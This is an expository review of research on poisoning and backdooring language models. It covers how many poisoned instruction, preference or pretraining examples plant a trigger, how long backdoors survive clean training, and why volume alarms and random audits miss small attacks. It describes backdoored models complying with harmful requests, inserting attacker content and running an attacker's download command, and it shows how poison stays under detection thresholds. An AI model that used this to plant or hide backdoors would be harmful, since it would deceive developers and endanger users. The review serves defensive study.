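Clarke and colleagues propose that clean data help the model learn which feature to associate with the poisoned response. If every review in a training set mentions the film *The Copper Lighthouse* and has the response "positive", the model can fit these examples by learning that reviews are positive, without using the title. If the set also includes reviews of other films, some of them negative and correctly labelled, that general rule fails, and the title becomes the best remaining explanation for the poisoned responses.

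They put this in a small regression model. The fraction L of the teacher's habit that the student shows when it sees the trigger is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Because the trigger is a small feature of the prompt, c is much larger than a. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean data are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

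The term c/n_p doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so the poison count limits the rate however much clean data there is. But the formula understates how sharply the rate falls with fewer poisoned examples. It predicts 25% for 500 and 21% for 400, whereas the actual rate dropped from 18% to nothing. The researchers treat the model as a simplified hypothesis, and it leaves out the optimiser and the batch.

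The experiments support the prediction about unrelated data, with one exception. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to 0%, and replacing half of them weakened the effect without removing it. In the exception, the poisoned examples were answers that game a stated scoring rule, each under a system prompt asking only for a passing grade. Under that prompt, the student gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time after training on poison alone, and 15.7% of the time when 80% of its data were honest answers to similar tasks. With general instruction data in place of the honest answers, the rate was 9.7%, still higher than with poison alone.

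A third experiment used no teacher model or hidden signal. Its 600 poisoned examples had obsolete bird names as responses, which pushed the model towards answering other questions like someone from the nineteenth century. With the trigger name in the prompt, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of answers after training on the poison alone and in 71.9% after the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names. Another language model scored the answers leniently. When a person checked a sample of the answers it had counted, from another model in the same experiment, only about half showed a consistent nineteenth-century character. The true rates are therefore lower, but a large difference remains, because such answers appeared almost only with the trigger.

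#### How thinly the poison can spread

Adding clean data helped only up to a point. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 128 and 25,000 clean lists, two runs peaked at 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, when a batch contained only 0.32 poisoned lists on average, they peaked at 0% and 2%. Clarke and colleagues suspected that batch size mattered, so they varied it while keeping 500 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave 0% in every run, although smaller batches mean more training steps. With batches of 256, which contain slightly more than one poisoned list on average, two of three runs reached 24%.

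Poison can still work at less than one example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones, or 0.48 per batch, the best rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%. Souly and colleagues ran their language test on GPT-3.5-turbo with a batch size of 1. In their largest training set, fewer than one batch in 1,000 contained any poison, and the attack still worked. Their poisoned answers showed the target behavior openly, by being in German, whereas the number lists carried only a faint statistical trace of theirs. A trace that faint may be lost among other gradients unless it recurs often enough, while a plain demonstration can work even when it appears rarely.

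The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also mattered. Most current training uses AdamW, which scales each weight's update according to that weight's recent gradients. When Clarke and colleagues instead used plain gradient descent to train a smaller Gemma model on the number lists, the model never answered the trigger name in German.

In their runs, three students that saw 50,000 different poisoned lists once each, among a million clean ones, answered in German 84.0% of the time. Students that saw 5,000 poisoned lists ten times each, among 100,000 clean ones, averaged 72.0% in one set of runs and 76.7% in another. Both groups had 50,000 exposures to poisoned lists and nearly the same number of training steps. Here ten passes over one example had almost as much effect as ten different examples, so the number of exposures predicted the result much better than the number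 of poisoned examples did. Repetition may be a worse substitute for new examples when the behaviour depends on variety, such as spreading to new tasks.

#### What follows for the count

These results still don't support the rule that an attack needs a fixed share of poisoned examples. A share of 0.4% was too small in the number-list experiment, while shares below 0.1% were enough for Souly and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues also found that the same share could give a high rate in a large training set and 0% in a small one. But the effect of a given number of poisoned examples also varies, since 5,000 had no effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

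A reasonable reading is that each attack has a minimum count, and that above it the surrounding data affect whether the model connects the behaviour with the trigger. Strong, direct poison depends little on those data, which usually contain helpful contrasting examples anyway. Every Llama training set in the 2025 experiments contained refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the language test contained ordinary English answers. Nobody tested whether 50 poisoned examples would have worked without these contrasts.

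A developer who trains a model on one contributor's examples and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that those examples are safe, because another contributor's honest work may supply the contrast they lack. How often this happens with real data is unknown. The experiments used language models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and mostly trained a small set of added weights, on data that the researchers built for the purpose.

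### Are larger models easier to poison?

The first evidence on whether larger models need more or fewer poisoned examples during instruction tuning was mixed. In 2023 Wan and colleagues made T5 models misclassify negative texts that named a character the researchers had chosen. The misclassification rate was 40% for the model with 770 million weights and nearly 100% for those with 3 billion and 11 billion. In their other attack, which aimed to spoil answers on any task, the largest model was the least affected.

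Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, objected that two experiments on three sizes of one model, without error bars, could not settle the matter. They trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples for five epochs. They poisoned up to 2% of the examples (100). Depending on the experiment, the poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests, to take a hostile slant on Joe Biden, or, through a backdoor, to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

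Larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster overall. For the code backdoor, the kind of attack closest to those in Souly's experiments, the researchers call the evidence for this suggestive but inconclusive. In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models appeared less susceptible. Every training set was the same size, so the study cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

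Bowen and colleagues' scoring also complicates the comparison. A judge model rated answers to harmful requests on whether the tested model refused and on how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured both because misuse takes willingness and ability. But a large model that has stopped refusing will probably write a more convincing answer than a small one, so a higher score may partly reflect skill the model had before it was poisoned. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning would not remove this effect, because a model that refuses does not show how well it could have answered.

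In 2026 *PoisonForge* reported no consistent relation between model size and vulnerability. Across 864 configurations, the correlation between a model's size class and its ASR was 0.05 after the researchers controlled for the other factors, too small to distinguish from chance. But the comparison mixes several families, and the results within families look more like those from 2024. On the poem task, the mean ASR for Qwen 2 models rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. The larger of the two Qwen 3 models was also more vulnerable, at 46.5% against 33.7%. Gemma 2 was again slightly less vulnerable at the larger size, with 38.4% at 2 billion and 35.8% at 9 billion, although a gap that small could come from the choice of data.

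These studies measured different things, and a relation could exist for some behaviours and not others. None of them gives a reason to expect that size alone protects a model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models' faster learning may cancel the diluting effect of their larger training sets. Their fine-tuning experiments cannot test this because they used only one size of Llama.

### Why the studies give no single minimum

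The table collects fine-tuning results from this section and earlier ones.

| Study | Poisoned examples | Training examples | Epochs | Exposures | Planted behaviour | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2023 | 100 | about 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | Favourable label for texts naming a character | 92.8% |
| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | 52 | 52,000 | 3 | 156 | Negative answers about a politician | 40% |
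| Qiang and colleagues, 2024 | 40 | 4,000 | 2 | 80 | Wrong label for negative film reviews | 84% to 97% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025 | 25 | 10,000 | 10 | 250 | Advertisement in review summaries | 69.4% |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 50 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 50 | Compliance with harmful requests | about 86% (fitted curve) |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 50 to 90 | Answers in German | above 80% |
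| *Thought-Transfer*, 2026 | 10 | 1,000 | 3 | 30 | Recommending an invented textbook | 79.0% |
| *PoisonForge*, 2026 | 10 | 1,010 | 6 | 60 | Attacker's item in poems | 38.8% on average, 91.5% at most |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2026 | 500 | 100,500 | 10 | 5,000 | Answers in German, learned from number lists | 18.0% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2026 | 5,000 | 105,000 | 10 | 50,000 | Answers in German, learned from number lists | 72.0% |

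The smallest number in the second column is 10, but fewer examples might also have worked. In both rows with that number, the researchers chose it in advance and found that the attack worked. Locating a threshold requires runs above and below it. Souly and colleagues report such runs, as do Tan and colleagues for their figure of 50, Clarke and colleagues for the drop between 500 and 400, and *SilentCall* for its figure of 750.

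The threshold also depends on what counts as success. Yan and colleagues needed 52 examples to slant a model's answers about a politician if a 40% success rate is enough, but even 520 examples reached only 44.5%, well short of an 80% standard. The average result in *PoisonForge* would miss both standards, though its best configuration would meet them.

The remaining differences are just as large. Exposures range from 30 to 50,000, and the models span several generations. Learning rates also differ, and changing the rate alone moved the number needed in one case from 20 to 90. Some behaviours need a single word, while others need a recommendation in the right place.

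For the same reasons, comparing rows cannot show whether the count or the share matters. Only the two rows from Souly and colleagues vary the size of the training set over a wide range while keeping the model, the behaviour and the training method the same.

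## When a few examples are not enough

Most of the low counts reported so far come from experiments that favoured the attacker. The model trained directly on responses the attacker had written, the researchers tested it soon afterwards, and the planted behaviour was usually simple. Without these advantages, an attack may need thousands of poisoned examples instead of dozens, or it may fail.

### How a rating reaches the model

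An attacker who contributes preference data usually controls less of what the model learns to write. Each entry, called a comparison, contains a prompt, two responses and a person's choice of the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the choices first train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). If the person chose response y₁ over y₂, the reward model's loss is

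L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function from the film-title classifier. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The gradient is again proportional to the size of the mistake, so a dishonest choice that contradicts what the reward model has learned has a large effect on it.

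The language model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

A backdoor has to survive both the training of the reward model and the training of the language model on its scores. Suppose a dishonest rater always prefers answers that recommend *The Copper Lighthouse*. The reward model has to learn to score those answers highly. The language model then has to write some of them during training, because only answers it writes can be rewarded. In instruction tuning, the attacker could write the recommendation directly into the training examples.

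### Two thousand comparisons

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how much of an attack is lost between the two steps. They used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights and a public set of about 42,500 comparisons in which people had chosen the less harmful response. To train a model that would comply with any harmful request containing a trigger, they poisoned some comparisons by adding the trigger to the prompt and swapping which response was marked as chosen.

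The reward model was easy to corrupt. The table shows how often the smaller one gave the safe response the higher score.

| Poison share | Poisoned comparisons | Safe response preferred, with trigger | Safe response preferred, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 74.5% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 74.1% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 74.4% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 74.1% |

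The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. Poisoning 0.5% had been enough to make the reward model favour harmful responses. The 5% share is about 2,130 comparisons, roughly forty times the 50 examples that Souly and colleagues later used to plant a similar backdoor through fine-tuning.

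Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poison for the same reason it tolerates the honest disagreement between raters that is common in preference data. They also note that attackers can't choose the responses the language model produces during the second step.

The 5% figure depends on the set-up. When the researchers poisoned only comparisons about murder, 3% was enough, though the backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics. A 3% share also worked for the general attack if the language model went through the second step twice, but the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. They take this as a sign that the poison share matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, since it saw about 2,550 in two passes at 3% and 2,130 in one pass at 5%. The inference is doubtful because only the second step was repeated, so the reward model had still learned from 1,280 poisoned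 comparisons and was less thoroughly corrupted than at 5%. The preference dataset was also the same size throughout, so these runs don't show whether an attack on a million comparisons would need 50,000 poisoned ones or still about 2,000.

The attack also relies on the developer reusing the raters' prompts in the second step. If the developer uses other prompts, the trigger never appears while the reward model is scoring the language model's responses, so the language model can't learn the backdoor.

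Rando and Tramèr found that instruction tuning on the same poisoned data, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts and topics, but Souly and colleagues later needed only 50 examples. Rando and Tramèr started from models that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and they took their harmful responses from an existing dataset. Souly and colleagues started from a model that already refused such requests and used complete harmful answers written for the purpose. No experiment has isolated which difference matters.

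### Smaller shares, similar counts

Poisoning 1% of the examples can be enough in a larger dataset. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 language model praise or criticise a chosen company or group in its ordinary answers, without a trigger. They added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to a set of 44,000 (4.6%) and 3,500 to a set of 349,000 (1%).

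The researchers used best-of-N instead of PPO. In this method, the language model generates 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model is trained on the chosen responses. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 cases by the researchers' standard, which required a rising trend and the wanted content in at least 10% of top-ranked answers. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, at least 95% of top-ranked answers praised the target, often when it had nothing to do with the question, which any user would notice.

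The number of poisoned examples in these two datasets and in Rando and Tramèr's successful attack ranges from about 2,000 to 3,500, while their share of the data ranges from 1% to 5%. This fits the idea that an attack needs a certain number of poisoned examples better than the idea that it needs a certain share, but the tasks and methods differ too much for this comparison to be a real test.

Baumgärtner and colleagues also helped the attacker by adding the poisoned responses to the supervised training that came before the three rounds, where they made up 5.1% of the examples in one dataset and 2.3% in the other. As a result, the language model was already writing some of the wanted content when the rounds began. The attack succeeded whenever more than 5.3% of the model's responses at that point contained that content. At that rate, about 82% of batches of 32 responses contain at least one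 such response for the reward model to pick, compared with about 15% at a rate of 0.5%.

When the researchers had an unpoisoned reward model rank the same responses, it chose few with the content the attacker wanted until most of the responses contained it. They did not retrain the language model on these choices, so this test only approximates an attack on the instruction data alone. It still suggests that an attack would be harder if the developer took instruction data and preference data from different sources.

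Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The backdoor then has to be learned in only one training stage, and the attacker may again be able to supply the text the model learns from.

The attack can fail even with thousands of poisoned examples. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO on 22 models, none newer than 2024, to try to make them mention a company or a political subject when a trigger was present. It poisoned 3% of a public collection that includes the 42,500 comparisons Rando and Tramèr used and the 44,000 in *Best-of-Venom*, so there were at least 2,600 poisoned examples. Averaged over four targets, the rate of mentions rose by 81.9 percentage points in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen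 model but by only 0.7 points in a 9-billion-parameter Yi model. Results for a single model also varied by target. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Donald Trump 47.0 points more often than a clean model did, but immigration only 0.8 points more often.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) confirms that poisoned data can still affect models trained with DPO. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. They also expressed unrequested negative views of AI more often in response to new prompts about it. Poisoned pairs made up 10% of the comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough.

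These attacks take less work than one might expect from the counts. A rater who spends two minutes on each comparison would finish 2,130 of them in 71 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work. That is not much more than the 50 hours estimated earlier for writing 100 instruction examples.

#### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker may not need to be a paid rater. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single chatbot user can plant new content through upvotes and downvotes, even though users vote only on text the model has produced. The user writes the prompt, and the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the user can draw out the wanted text and reinforce it with votes. After the developer trains on the votes, the change affects every user. The researchers planted invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code.

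Preference training can change what a model states as fact as well as its tone. In practice, an attacker who poisons preference data also has to get past the developer's data selection, just like one who submits prompts.

### Clean training after the poison

Unrelated clean data never weaken the backdoor in the film-title classifier, but Souly and colleagues found that in real models, clean data do weaken it if they come last. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B first on all the poisoned examples and refusals, then on ordinary instructions. After about 100,000 ordinary examples, the attack success rate (ASR) had fallen almost to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

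This seems to contradict their main finding, that 100,000 clean examples mixed in with the poison hardly weaken it. A likely explanation is that when the two are mixed, the model keeps seeing poison until near the end of training, which restores the poison's effect as clean examples weaken it. If 50 poisoned examples are scattered at random among 100,000, one appears about every 2,000 examples, and on average only about 2,000 clean ones follow the last.

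Poison at the end of training has no later examples to weaken its effect, but it can still fail if there is too little of it. In sets of 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned examples at the end worked very well, but 20 at the end failed, while 20 at the beginning had some lasting effect. When only 1,000 ordinary examples came first, fewer poisoned ones were needed at the end. The researchers suspect that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights to a region where the behaviour is harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation. They also describe poison at the beginning as mostly ineffective overall, so its advantage is small. With a learning rate that fell steadily during training, poison at the end did little because the last steps were so small.

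The attack was strongest when the poison was spread evenly through the training data, as it is when a developer shuffles the data. Order matters more if the developer trains in stages, for example first on a downloaded dataset and then on carefully checked examples. The effect of any poison in the downloaded dataset would then have to last through the whole second stage.

Backdoors can fade slowly and irregularly. The researchers also gave Pythia, a 2023 model, the language-switching backdoor and then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. They had mixed in the poison in three ways, and each backdoor began with an ASR near 100%. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one that dropped faster than another early on was later the stronger of the two. In a related run, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. A little clean training stopped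 this, which can make a backdoor harder to find, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Some planted behaviour hardly fades with clean training. In *Thought-Transfer*, three epochs of clean reasoning data weakened the invented-textbook behaviour by only one percentage point. None of these results alone is therefore enough to determine how much clean training would remove an unknown backdoor.

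### A hundred corrections

Clean examples aimed at the planted behaviour work much faster. Souly and colleagues trained two GPT-3.5-turbo models to answer in German when a trigger was present, using 90 poisoned examples among 10,000 for one and 180 among 10,000 for the other. They then trained both on German questions with English answers. Fifty to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 the attack success rate fell below 30%. On the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 such examples brought the rate close to zero.

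The corrections worked without containing the trigger, which is encouraging for a defender who doesn't know it. But the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was answering in German, and chose corrections that taught the model to answer in English. A real defender would not know whether to correct the model's language, its opinion of a politician or its choice of software library. The test therefore shows how quickly a developer could repair a backdoor after finding out what it does, but gives much less reason to expect routine training to remove one that nobody has noticed.

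The objection is weaker for some attacks than for others. Every developer of a public chatbot already trains it to refuse harmful requests, and this training works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but few developers would think to train a model not to recommend an invented shop.

GPT-3.5-turbo may also have been unusually easy to correct. The researchers think OpenAI's service probably changes only a small number of weights during fine-tuning, which would confine the backdoor to those weights.

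#### Evidence that backdoors last

The best-known contrary evidence is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write insecure code or a hostile phrase under certain conditions, then gave it standard safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratch text before answering. Supervised training on good responses was the most effective remedy, particularly for smaller models. This result agrees with the correction test.

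Hubinger's team planted the backdoors and controlled the training. They studied how long an established backdoor lasts, so their results aren't evidence that one learned from 50 examples would last as long.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that made the models produce gibberish survived both instruction tuning and DPO, but backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Routine safety training may explain the difference, since it contains many refusals of harmful requests but nothing that discourages gibberish after a trigger phrase.

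In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested poison meant to make a model favour one named entity over another. At the same 0.1% share, it strongly affected the pretrained models, whether the poisoned text looked like a chat or like ordinary prose. After instruction tuning, larger models retained less of the effect than smaller ones. Hubinger's team found the opposite trend with size, as did a second study from 2026.

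### Commands that an agent runs

That study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), concerns an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that fetches and executes a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could tamper with only the pretraining data, and everything the developer did afterwards was clean.

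The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or about 500,000 documents given the poison's design. The models then went through instruction tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 comparisons, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. The trigger was either a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, or an ordinary-looking type of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

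The researchers counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Most other studies count single attempts, so the table gives both figures, measured after the last training stage and averaged over three runs.

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
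|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The widely quoted 92.7% therefore corresponds to an ordinary ASR of about 51%. The rare-string figures also show that successes cluster on certain prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each attempt, 44% of prompts would produce it at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

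Later training did little to remove the backdoor. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. The rate was much lower before instruction tuning because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean instruction tuning raised it by teaching the model to act as an agent.

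#### Fewer documents

The results change with less poison. Hu and colleagues ran each setting below once. As before, the last column gives the share of prompts on which the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts after all training was complete.

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poison share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
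| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

At a share of 0.01% or less, no model produced the command on more than 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The researchers emphasise that the backdoor persisted even with 2,500 documents, and the 0% rate on the same tasks without the trigger confirms this. But 1.4% of prompts corresponds to about 0.07% of single responses, far below any success threshold used elsewhere in this literature.

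These runs are too noisy to show whether the count or the share matters. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which is almost certainly chance. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, but at most 9.4% in its three runs at the higher share of 0.1%.

#### Why 250 documents were enough for gibberish

Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant their gibberish backdoor. In Hu's experiments, 250 documents had no effect in any of five runs, which covered all three model sizes. Several differences between the two attacks could explain this.

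The number of examples an attack needs depends partly on how exact the output has to be. Almost any string of random tokens counts as gibberish, so the model can't get a particular token wrong. Switching to German is more demanding, but a model that already knows German mostly has to start in it and can then continue as it would with any German text. A command has to contain the attacker's exact address. If the command is 30 tokens long and the model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it produces the full command in only 21% of attempts.

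Hu's poison also had to work in a format it never contained. The models learned about the command from web-style documents but had to use it in a conversation with a user. Souly's team, by contrast, tested for gibberish by having a pretrained model continue ordinary text, much like the text in the poisoned documents.

Finally, the gibberish test came straight after pretraining, so the backdoor didn't have to survive any later training. Hu's results don't show whether clean training removed the weaker command backdoors. With 2,500 or 50,000 documents, success was already below 1% in the largest model after instruction tuning, the first point at which it could act as an agent, so the model may never have learned the behaviour well.

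The number of documents needed to make a model produce gibberish is therefore a poor estimate of the number needed to make an agent take a harmful action. For poisoned instruction data, *SilentCall* is the closer comparison, because its attacker could write examples in the format the agent uses. Its minimum of 750 examples is several times the count for a language switch but far below the number of documents in Hu's successful attacks. The backdoors in both studies triggered fairly fixed actions. A backdoor that adapts its commands to each computer, or hides a different flaw in each program it writes, might need more examples, and Hu and colleagues leave that question open.

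A failed attack is also weak evidence that a given amount of poison is safe, because the same amount may succeed in a different form. The successful documents in Hu's study described the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger and a 0.1% share of poison, these documents produced a 92.7% success rate in the largest model, while example conversations produced 3.2%.

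## Why alarms based on volume miss small attacks

Volume-based alarms can reveal an attack even when developers can't recognise the poisoned examples by reading them. They fire when one source supplies too much of a dataset, many items look alike, or the mix of labels shifts, as can happen when an attacker floods the dataset. But some attacks need only a few dozen or a few hundred examples, however much unrelated clean data surrounds them, and that many hardly change the totals of a large dataset. The alarms would work well if every attack needed a fixed share of the data, because attackers would then have to submit more examples as datasets grew.

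### Alarms designed for floods

The best-documented alarms protect spam filters and voting sites rather than instruction data. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns partly from users' reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) wrote that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate.

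Bursztein recommends three safeguards. The first is to stop a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying much of the training data, by capping each user's examples or giving less weight to examples from users who report a lot. The second is to compare a newly trained model's outputs with the old model's on the same traffic. The third is a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content, which a new model must classify accurately before release.

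Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) advises engineers to find out who can contribute training data and what its normal statistics are, measure its distribution every day, and raise an alert when the distribution varies. Public collections of human-written text also use some volume checks. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a collection of chatbot dialogues written by volunteers, filtered out spam and released it separately.

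These safeguards suit Gmail because the spammers wanted to change how the filter treats spam in general, so they needed enough reports of their own to outweigh millions of honest ones. Someone who plants a backdoor on an obscure film title has almost no honest data to outweigh.

The table shows how 100 poisoned examples compare with three common checks as the dataset grows.

| | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
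|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that a 1% limit allows from one source | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Shift in an even label split if 100 labels are false | 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
| Sampling error of that split | 0.5 points | 0.16 points | 0.05 points |
| Random examples to read for a 95% chance of drawing a poisoned one | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

### Limits on one source

Under a 1% limit, a contributor who submits 100 examples, all poisoned, reaches the limit in a set of 10,000. In a set of 1,000,000, the limit is 10,000 examples, and the same contributor reaches only a hundredth of it. To keep the limit at 100 examples, the developer would have to lower it to 0.01%.

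A limit that low would mostly affect honest people. InstructGPT's average contractor supplied 2.5% of the prompts, so even a 1% limit would have flagged ordinary work. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper about a site where people vote on models' answers, reports that the volunteer project OpenAssistant had 13,500 contributors. They submitted 152,867 messages, or about 11 each on average, but a small number of power users wrote a significant proportion. A cap of 100 messages per account would have restricted the most productive volunteers, while a 1% cap would have let any one account submit more than 1,500.

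Some sites instead limit how fast an account can act. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests basing the limit on normal users' activity, such as the median. If each account may perform m actions, an attack that takes A actions needs A/m accounts, rounded up. The limit therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. It works better for a vendor that has verified its contractors' identities than for a site where anyone can open an account, and Bursztein reports that rate limits have helped create a black market in accounts.

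### Similar items and label proportions

A check for repeated items has to set a limit on how similar items can be. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) demonstrates such a check for votes. If a user casts the same vote in a set number of consecutive comparisons, the site discards that user's next 200 votes. Requiring a longer run of identical votes affects fewer normal users but also detects less rigging.

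The same trade-off applies to training examples. A hundred poisoned reviews of *The Copper Lighthouse* may have little in common except the film's title, and honest reviews of any other film have just as much in common. A threshold strict enough to flag the poisoned reviews would therefore flag every group of reviews about one film. In trigger-free poisoning, the instructions may not share any distinctive phrase.

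Label proportions are easier to analyse. Suppose half the reviews in a dataset are positive and an attacker changes k of the N labels from "negative" to "positive". The positive share rises by k/N. Even without an attack, the share in a random sample varies by about 1/(2√N), its sampling error. Dividing the first by the second gives the size of the shift in sampling errors:

k/N ÷ 1/(2√N) = 2k/√N

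One hundred false labels amount to 2 sampling errors when N is 10,000, 0.63 when N is 100,000 and 0.2 when N is 1,000,000. If the alarm fires at two sampling errors, an attacker can falsify about √N labels before triggering it, which is 316 when N is 100,000 and 1,000 when N is 1,000,000.

The calculation overstates how well the alarm would work. If the attacker adds 100 new positive examples instead of changing existing labels, the shift is half as large. The share of positive reviews also changes for ordinary reasons, such as a new project or a badly received film, so a threshold of two sampling errors would often trigger the alarm when nothing was wrong. And most instruction data consist of open-ended answers, which have no label proportions to monitor.

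A daily check, as Marshall and colleagues recommend, would catch a sudden flood of false labels but not someone working at a normal pace. If 1,000 reviews arrive in a day, the sampling error in the day's split is 1.6 points. A contractor who spends half an hour on each example can write 16 in eight hours, and 16 false labels would shift the split by 1.6 points, the same as the sampling error.

### Random audits

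A random audit doesn't depend on totals, but it also becomes less effective as the dataset grows. Each randomly chosen example has a probability of k/N of being poisoned. The chance that m such examples include no poison is

(1 − k/N)^m ≈ e^(−mk/N)

An auditor reading a random sample has to read about 3N/k examples for a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned example, where N is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, the auditor has to read about 3,000, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If 100 of a million are poisoned, the auditor has to read about 30,000, which takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Reading only 3,000 of the million gives a 26% chance of drawing any poisoned examples.

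The auditor must also recognise a poisoned example when reading it. If the probability of doing so is r, and k of the N examples are poisoned, the number to read rises to about 3N/(kr). With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 and a recognition rate of one half, that is 6,000. The rate may be far lower for clean-label examples, which look correct. At a rate of 1%, the formula gives 300,000, three times the size of the dataset. Reading the whole dataset once would give a 63% chance of recognising at least one of the 100 poisoned examples.

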